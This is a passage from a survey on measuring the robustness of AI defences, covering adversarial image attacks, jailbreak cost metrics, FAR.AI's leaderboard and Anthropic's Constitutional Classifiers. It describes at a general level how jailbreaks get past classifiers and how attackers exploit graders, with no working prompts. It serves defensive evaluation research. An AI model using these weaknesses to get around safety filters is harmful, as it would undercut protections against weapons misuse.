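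A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can also overstate how robust a defence is. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the network with the deliberately useless gradient to 18.5%, far below what the network's developers claimed, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% at almost the same limit on pixel changes. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Even if a defence does well against it, the evaluator still has to build an attack for that defence.

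### The price of robustness in ordinary accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard of image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard is reliable partly because it excludes designs that a fixed set of attacks tests badly. Classifiers with no usable gradient or with random answers, for example, usually defeat standard attacks without being more robust. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

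In 2021, the best model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, classified 92.23% of clean images correctly and 66.56% of attacked ones. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% on attacked ones for the most robust model on the leaderboard, which has no entries after 2024. Accuracy on attacked images rose by about nine points, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of them.

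Bunzel is mainly interested in how much this robustness reduces accuracy on clean images. Papers on robust models seldom include an ordinary model's accuracy on the same images, so Bunzel looked up the figures for 186 models on the leaderboard. The table gives averages for three sets of images. The last column compares robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel could find a match.

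| Images | Robust models | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Best ordinary model, clean | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and sometimes more training data. However, the exact matches cover only 41 of the CIFAR-10 models and 10 of the CIFAR-100 models, and the limit on changes is stricter for ImageNet (4/255), so the rows do not show which kind of image is hardest to defend.

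Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Take the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% on attacked ones, and an ordinary model with 99.5% and 0%. (Athalye and colleagues found that models with no effective defence fall to about 0% at this limit.) If a share $q$ of all images are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

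$$0.936(1-q) + 0.753q > 0.995(1-q),$$

which holds once $q$ exceeds about 7%. Few services see attacks that often. An operator facing rarer attacks would choose the robust model only if a successful attack did more harm than an ordinary mistake. If one image in a thousand were an attack, it would have to do about 78 times as much harm.

### Checks on the attack

The results of a faulty evaluation often contain signs of the fault, as they did for the thermometer defence. Athalye and colleagues list several of these signs, and most of the checks below come from that list.

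Giving an attack more steps or allowing it larger changes should never lower its success rate, because the attacker can still stop early or make small changes. If the rate does fall, the search is unstable or the tester kept the last attempt instead of the best one. If the rate is still rising when the steps run out, the search ended too early. A rate that has levelled off doesn't prove the attack was strong. Croce and Hein found that the usual gradient attack stops improving after a few steps at most settings, often at a poor result, so testers can learn little about an attack's strength from its number of steps.

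An attack with no limit on its changes should succeed every time, because it can replace the picture with a different one. An attack with a generous limit should succeed nearly as often. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn all pictures into the same grey square, so any classifier can only guess. The developers of one of the thirteen defences ran attacks at this limit on handwritten digits and could not bring accuracy down to zero. Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were inadequate.

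Testers compare levels of access for a similar reason. An attacker who can see the gradient is free to ignore it, so full access should give at least as high a success rate as access to scores or decisions alone. When Croce and Hein ran their four attacks on the network with the useless gradient, the one that uses no gradients cut accuracy to 20%, while the best of the other three cut it only to 32%. Random changes are an even simpler comparison, since they shouldn't find failures that a guided search misses.

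As with a static test set, the tester should also run the attack on the system without its defence. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* points out that if the undefended model also appears robust, the defence may be contributing nothing. Alternatively, the attack may be broken.

Finally, the attack has to take account of every component of the system. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied blurs each picture before classifying it, which undid 80% of the alterations made by an attacker who ignored the blur. When they included the blur in the search, the attack needed no larger changes than on an undefended classifier. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences gave little more protection than the individual defences. The search may concentrate on one or two important components, as several of the attacks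 by Tramèr and colleagues did, but the tester has to count successes against the complete system.

A failed check sometimes reveals a different weakness from the one the tester was looking for. Standard attacks did poorly against one of the thirteen defences, but a few thousand random changes per image cut its accuracy on digits to below 50%. The changes were irrelevant, because the classifier used random sampling and misread the same unaltered digit 5–10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting one image until the classifier got it wrong.

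*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a more direct test. The tester plants inputs that defeat the defence, then runs the attack to see whether it finds them. If the attack misses them, its failure to find other such inputs is little evidence that none exist. According to the paper, this test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist of evaluation flaws are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. For example, Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of one of the thirteen defences, a detector said to catch 71.4% of altered images. Their attack reduced its detection rate to 0%, below its false positive rate on ordinary images.

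### A set of results that fails two checks

Suppose a company adds a cleaning step to its filter for violent pictures, meant to remove any alterations before the filter decides. Testers take 500 violent pictures that the filter normally blocks and alter them. The attack success rate is the share of these altered pictures that get through. The numbers are invented.

| Cleaning step | Attacker's access | Search | Largest change per pixel | Attack success rate |
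|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Full internals | 100 steps | 8/255 | 98% |
| Yes | Full internals | 100 steps | 8/255 | 12% |
| Yes | Full internals | 1,000 steps | 8/255 | 13% |
| Yes | Scores only | 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 31% |
| Yes | Full internals | 1,000 steps | No limit | 58% |

The company might want to announce that the cleaning step cuts successful attacks from 98% to 13%. Two results seem to support this claim: the attack works on the undefended copy, and running it for ten times as many steps made almost no difference, so the search appears to have found all there was to find.

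The other two rows contradict this. An attacker who saw only scores got 90 more pictures through than one with full access, a difference far too large to be chance. With no limit on the changes, the full-access search could have turned each picture into a landscape, which the filter would pass, but it failed on 42% of them. The search is therefore faulty. It succeeds when the cleaning step is absent, so the cleaning step most likely hides the gradient. The extra steps didn't help because the search had no useful direction to follow.

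For now, the company can say only that attackers within the limit succeed on at least 31% of the pictures. If the testers count every picture that got through in either the scores-only attack or the 1,000-step attack, the figure will be between 31% and 44%, depending on the overlap. The company still has no estimate of how well the cleaning step works. The testers should rebuild the full-access attack to handle the cleaning step, then run every row again. If the new attack gets 90% of the pictures through, the cleaning step has achieved little. If it gets 35% through, does at least as well as the scores-only attack, and reaches 100% when the limit is removed, the company has some reason to think that the cleaning step helps.

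### Which checks work for text

An evaluator of a text filter can also remove the filter and rerun the attack, compare attackers with different levels of access, and make sure that the attack covers every component. Checking that an unlimited attack reaches 100% success is much less useful for text, because attacks on text are usually unlimited from the start. Any usable filter also lets harmless text such as "good morning" through, so an attack can trivially reach 100% unless a grader confirms that the harmful request is still there. A better check is to plant a known weakness. The evaluator could train a copy of the filter without any examples of one family of jailbreaks, then see whether the testers find the gap.

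Text also lacks a standard, low-compute attack like AutoAttack. Rando and colleagues explain that gradients are less useful for text because words are discrete, so an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. There is also no formula for harmfulness that a search could maximize, and the automated methods of early 2025 tended to produce gibberish. Many of the successful attacks relied on role-play or on persuasion over several messages, which people do well.

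In image classification, automated attacks had outperformed people, but Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still found worse failures in language models than programs did. In the re-test of 12 defences, people beat a search that had more information than they had. A result like this, as in the invented table, is a warning sign that the search was not at full strength. OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red favour programs, but an important test should use both people and programs, and count each request as defeated if either succeeds.

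Some of the difficulties did not arise in the work on images. A developer can build a filter from the same language model that the evaluator uses as a grader. The filter then blocks everything the grader would label harmful, so it gets a perfect score even if it lets harmful material through. Companies also update their systems without announcing it, so a tester who tries to repeat a suspicious result may be testing a different system.

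### Is progress still possible?

Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work on attacks and defences may produce no meaningful progress. The narrow problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after ten years, even though researchers could define it exactly and measure success by counting errors. The problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, so they argue that researchers have little hope of progress there if they cannot make progress on the narrow problem.

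The best reply is that an operator faces an easier version of the problem that image researchers failed to solve. An image classifier has to name the right object in every altered picture, whereas a filter only has to stop one kind of behaviour and can block a message just for looking suspicious. Rando and colleagues mention this view, and also the view that several imperfect layers of defence might be safe enough in practice. An operator can also measure progress without an agreed limit on the text attackers may use, by timing how long attackers take to succeed, as in the AI Security Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with over 7 hours.

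This is a good answer to the claim that defences cannot improve, but a weaker one on evaluation. A filter that blocks whatever looks suspicious also blocks harmless users, so its false positives are the equivalent of the clean accuracy that robust image classifiers lose. The 7 hours came from a search by particular people using the methods they knew, and someone who finds a better method could cut that time to minutes without any change in the system. The accuracy figures for the thirteen image defences also came from a search, and most of their developers had tried to adapt the attack.

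## Reporting the attacker's cost and the limits of a failed search

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker had, so two systems with similar rates at one number of tries can have very different rates at another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. With one answer per request, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 1.0% of the requests and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with 1.6%, a difference of two requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. Some of these answers may have been wrongly graded as harmful, and such errors add up over so many answers, but the same grader judged both models, so errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

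An evaluator can report the success rate at several budgets or the effort each success took. The table compares four measures of effort with the "Resilience Gap", which measures the effect of attacks instead.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Working time until a skilled attacker succeeds | Depends on the person and on which attacks are already public |
| Finds per thousand attempts | Working jailbreaks per 1,000 tries | Depends on what counts as a try |
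| Computation | Arithmetic operations the attack uses | Omits human work and rises with the size of the model |
| Dollars | Usually the price of the queries | Omits wages and the cost of building tools |
| Resilience Gap | Fall in a safety score under attack | Does not measure effort |

### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes of expert work to break one system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later. The two attacks performed similarly, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

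But the tasks were different, because only the later system required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, other attackers could start using it within minutes and continue until the company blocked it.

The fortyfold difference is also not a growth rate for the whole industry. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Models that anyone can download were especially quick to break, because an attacker can remove their trained refusals and switch off any monitor. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

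AISI eventually broke every system it tested, so expert hours measured only how long these defences delayed an attacker. AISI considers the delay valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The results cover models released up to October 2025.

Evaluators also need to count the hours of testers who fail. Suppose five people attack a filter. Two succeed, after 10 and 20 hours, and three give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers took 15 hours on average, but the team spent 150 hours in total, or 75 hours per success. Reporting only the 15-hour average would make the filter look five times easier to break.

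### Computation and the risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by adding up the arithmetic operations performed by the model under attack, any model that helps write the attack, and the grader. A language model with $N$ parameters performs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words).

They let each attack make up to ten queries per request. For each query budget $\lambda$, they calculate the share of requests that the attack has defeated, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computation it has used per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. The computation needed for 50% risk is the point at which the curve first reaches half of the requests:

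$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\big\}.$$

If the attack never defeats half of the requests within ten queries, they record this figure as infinite.

An attack that picks from a list of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% of requests to the one with 7 billion. But reaching 50% risk took 2.8 times as many operations on the larger model, 22.8 trillion compared with 8.2 trillion.

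The attack did not necessarily need 2.8 times as many queries on the larger model. By the formula, a 250-token answer takes 0.25 trillion operations on the small model and 3.5 trillion on the large one, so the attack uses more computation on the large model even if it succeeds after the same number of queries on both. The same problem affects the study's finding that a gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation on the larger model, which has about 15 times as many parameters.

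Two models of the same size give a cleaner comparison. The template attack succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 83% of requests to a version with extra safety training. It took 21.2 trillion operations to reach 50% risk on the original and 24.5 trillion, about 16% more, on the safety-trained version. When the attack instead used another language model to keep rewriting the prompt, the safety-trained version was easier to break than the original at low computation and harder at high computation, so a test at a single level of computation would have shown only one of these results.

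The training made the model more vulnerable to the gradient attack, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had trained on attacks in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces strings of text unlike anything in that training. A single figure for how hard the model is to break would not show this increase.

All of these results concern the models' own refusals. No model had a separate classifier in front of it, and none of the attacks adapted to a defence. An evaluator can use the same method on a classifier, but should count only the computation the attacker pays for. Someone attacking a company's service pays to run the company's classifier only through the price of a query.

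### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a measure that compares a system's safety score on ordinary test prompts with its score under a standard set of jailbreaks. The same grader judges both sets of answers. In this early version of the consortium's benchmark, the average score under attack fell by 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and by 25.27 points for five models that also accept images.

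The gap between a system's safety scores with and without attacks can mislead on its own, because a score that starts low can't fall as far. Suppose one system's score falls from 98% to 78% under attack, and another's falls from 60% to 50%. The second system has half the gap but is less safe both with and without attacks. Evaluators should publish both scores along with the gap. MLCommons runs a fixed set of attacks, so the gap also doesn't measure how much more effort an attacker would need to do more damage.

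### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI, July 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put a price on jailbreaks. The researchers collected 67 known techniques, such as ways of framing a request, additions that make refusal less likely, and ways of encoding text. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic framings, and had one experienced red-teamer specify another 500.

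They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half of a domain's requests were tried on 24 new ones, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

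| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | no finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | no finds |

The expert-guided set was half the size of the random one, so comparing totals understates how much the expert's choices mattered. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% in the random search to 77% with the expert's choices on Grok 4.5, a 12-fold increase, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 26-fold increase. The expert used the same techniques as the random search and did not tailor the combinations to any model, so the gain came from knowing which techniques tend to work.

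These counts also show why a rate per thousand attempts needs a definition of "attempt". Grok 4.5 had 63 finds per 1,000 combinations, but each combination took at least 40 queries (eight in each of five domains), so it had fewer than two finds per 1,000 queries.

The counts are probably too low, because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the successes that people confirmed. It also wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every jailbreak, one that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% cut-off.

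The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average. These misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. They can't fully explain it, since ten expert-guided combinations did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Filters probably contributed too. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5's service blocked at least 80% of biology requests before the model produced anything, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked at least 97%.

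### From finds to dollars

The $58 and $278 are simply the total spending on random search divided by the number of finds. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If a combination works on at least half of them, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first combination that passes. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

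$$\bar c \times \big[\,8 + \bar s\,(103 - 8)\,\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times \rho.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a query, and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the short test. The bracketed term is therefore the average number of queries per combination. $N$ is the number of combinations and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries an average of $N/W$ combinations to find one that does. The factor $\rho$ corrects for successful combinations that resemble each other.

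Suppose a query costs 10 cents and, of 1,000 combinations, 5% pass the short test and 2% pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 queries per combination, which costs about $1.28. Finding one combination that works takes an average of 50 tries and costs about $64.

To calculate $\rho$, the researchers measure how much each pair of successful combinations overlaps: the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that either uses. They leave out techniques common to every combination. If there are $k$ equally successful combinations and every pair has the same overlap $o$, the factor is

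$$\rho = 1 + (k-1)\,o.$$

If 20 finds have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 1 and the estimated cost stays at $64. If each pair has an overlap of one half, $\rho$ is 10.5 and the estimate rises to about $670.

The researchers make this correction because ten versions of one trick represent only one weakness, so a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed. That is true, but the correction isn't justified for the attacker they describe. Someone who draws at random from 1,000 combinations, 20 of which work, needs about 50 draws whether or not the 20 resemble each other. The overlap matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all 20 with one fix. Reporting the attacker's effort without the correction, and the number of distinct weaknesses separately, would be clearer.

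Excluding biology, the corrected estimates by domain range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, where the formula gives $206. The lower figure appears to be the average spending per jailbreak found. The study doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested, because a jailbreak counted if it worked in one domain, and random search found none in biology.

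All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the work of building those tools. The researchers treat the figures as a way to compare models rather than as absolute prices.

### The floor of $14,200

When a search finds nothing, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace $W$ with 3, because finding nothing in 1,000 tries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 3 per 1,000. The attacker would then need to try about 333 combinations on average. They present the resulting cost, about $14,200, as the minimum an attacker would have to spend against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

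That wording is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less than the average. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who spent a tenth of the average cost would have nearly a 10% chance of finding one that worked.

The size of the floor is also doubtful. The researchers give the same figure for every model, although query prices differ, and they give it whether or not the attacker runs the short test first. By their formula, the short test should make the search much cheaper when almost every combination fails, because the attacker drops each failing combination after 8 queries instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the short test, the average cost for one who uses it could be as low as about $1,100.

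The ranking of the models doesn't depend on the floor, because a difference between 18 finds and none from the same 1,000 combinations is too large to be due to chance.

A more serious limit is that the study excluded adaptive attacks. The researchers left them out because an adaptive search for so many combinations would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. One excluded method is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues that got past Anthropic's classifiers when Zhu and colleagues tested it.

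The zeros therefore support the claim that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these 1,500 combinations of known techniques, but not the claim that breaking either model costs at least $14,200. The study has no data on whether an adaptive attack would cost more than that or much less. The failures of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more informative, because fixed attacks broke both models and an attacker who can also adapt should do at least as well.

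### What zero finds prove

If each try has the same probability $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of no success in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 tries produce no successful attack, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. Bounding the rate at 1% takes 299 tries without a success, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million.

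The bound applies only to tries drawn in the same way, and it doesn't cover techniques outside the 67. If 0.3% of FAR.AI's 100 million or more combinations worked, there would still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. An expert might find one quickly, since the expert's choices on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked far more often than random ones.

It also assumes that the test recognises every working jailbreak. If it recognises only a share $d$ of them, the bound becomes

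$$\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

If a test misses half of all universal jailbreaks, 1,000 tries with none reported can rule out only rates above 0.6%. The evaluator can estimate $d$, the share of universal jailbreaks the test detects, by adding jailbreaks known to work and counting how many the test reports.

A test that finds no failures does less to distinguish between two possible failure rates when both are very low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this by comparing pairs of rates in which one is twice the other. Suppose an evaluator thinks that rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, then runs 520 prompts and sees no failure. That result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so the evaluator should now be about 93% confident that the lower rate is correct. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would raise that confidence only from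 50% to about 56%. When the higher rate is one in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure don't double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

A single failure can be stronger evidence than a clean result when failures are rare. In the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while no failures multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is the stronger evidence, because an evaluator would expect several failures at the higher rate.

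Kaur applies the same reasoning to skilled attacks. Suppose an attack defeats 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. If the attack instead defeats 85% of strong systems, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, and evaluators seldom know the real ones, but they show why a high success rate elsewhere doesn't by itself make an attack a good test. The attack must work much more often on systems with the weakness than on systems without it.

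FAR.AI's expert-guided combinations meet this condition for one question. They worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and never on Claude Fable 5, which is overwhelming evidence that Fable 5 does not share Grok 4.5's weakness to them. But they can't be used to tell whether a system would also resist adaptive attacks.

When an adaptive search fails, the evaluator should report the hours spent, the testers' experience and the approaches they tried, without converting the result into a probability. Two hundred hours of failed searching are not equivalent to 200 independent one-hour tries, because the team may have spent most of that time on one bad idea.

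### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts before launch may see no failures, then serve millions of prompts of the same kind. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen at the larger scale. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt, rather than recording only whether it fails in a single try. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability still helps estimate the risk.

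Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. The researchers found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and use the curve to predict $Q(n)$ for a larger $n$.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. The worst prompt the developer has seen works once in 10,000 tries, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to work about once in ten.

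A probability of $10^{-8}$ is too small to measure by asking the model repeatedly, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, word for word. This is quick, but it leaves out all the other ways of giving the same information.

The tests used prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A smaller experiment estimated the probabilities by sampling real answers. Its forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75%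 of the time. The models were early versions of Claude from 2024, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

The method depends on the later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. A developer going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would extend the curve by a factor of a million, and no experiment has tested whether the forecasts stay accurate that far.

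Angell and colleagues make the individual probabilities cheaper to measure. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, collect answers from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose that the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and that each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then

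$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.0001.$$

The researchers could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needed for the same accuracy. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits developers better than outside testers. Harmless-looking rewrites of a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so any forecast based on fixed wording can fail when the wording changes.

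### Mathematical certificates

Forecasts and failed searches cannot rule out that an attacker will find something new. A certificate can, within limits, because it proves that no permitted change to an input will alter the classifier's verdict. Researchers have mostly developed certificates for images. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put into its standard form.

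The method turns any image classifier into a more stable one. It adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the noisy copies of the new picture overlap heavily with those of the old one, so most of the labels stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues calculated exactly how large a change this can withstand. With two categories, if the leading verdict has probability $p_A$ under noise of strength $\sigma$, no change smaller than

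$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it with the same bound as for zero finds. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same verdict, $p_A$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is about 0.69. A thousand random tries can give a worst-case guarantee here because a theorem connects random noise to the worst possible change of a given size. No such theorem connects a random sample of jailbreaks to the best one an attacker could write.

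The guarantee covers only small changes, and obtaining it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 49% under any change smaller than 0.5. For changes smaller than 3, the best classifier was provably right on only 12%, and it was right on 44% of unaltered pictures. An attacker who changed every pixel of a standard ImageNet picture by 4/255, the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard, would make a change of about 6 on the same scale.

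Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of changes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a series of negative results about it. The method is of limited use for text filters because there is no suitable measure of distance between texts. Two requests for the same dangerous instructions may have no words in common, and adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. A certificate for small edits would not cover a request that an attacker has completely rewritten.

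## A worked case: Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since January 2025 the company has published tests of several versions, reporting how many ordinary requests the filters refused and how well they resisted attacks. Outsiders carried out many of the attacks, but the main figures come from Anthropic, which chose the questions, ran the grader and decided which jailbreaks counted.

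The name comes from the "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each rule, and Anthropic then translates them, paraphrases them or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on the results, along with a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

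The first versions used two classifiers. One read the user's message, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after each word or piece of a word how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

### The prototype

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Participants all tried to get answers to the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a rubric as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) from usage logs and participants' own reports, but they warn that people may have overstated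 their hours.

None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, because the researchers had prioritized robustness. The test showed that a filter could withstand thousands of hours of attacks by this group, though this one refused too often for any commercial product.

Nine of the reports answered more than six of the ten questions. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial success may not be enough for a long technical process. It is based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all of that person's reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed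 answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

This treats the steps as independent and allows one try at each. An attacker who could switch to another jailbreak after a failure, or find a missing step in a textbook, would do better. So Willison's objection has merit, and Anthropic's researchers later began counting partial jailbreaks too.

Some of the nine near misses may have been less serious than they looked. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best attackers mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording questions until they seemed harmless or by drawing out very long answers that earned rubric points through their length. The choice of questions also mattered a great deal, since attackers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

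To measure how much each safeguard contributed, the researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. Claude with its ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that many answers no longer contained what they wanted.

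### A cheaper successor

The researchers then built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the rules describing harmless content, and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. The refusal rate for ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

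The 95% comes from a static test, although the researchers excluded the held-out set's techniques from the training examples and designed some of the attempts to get past classifiers. They also chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% somewhat overstates the classifiers' performance.

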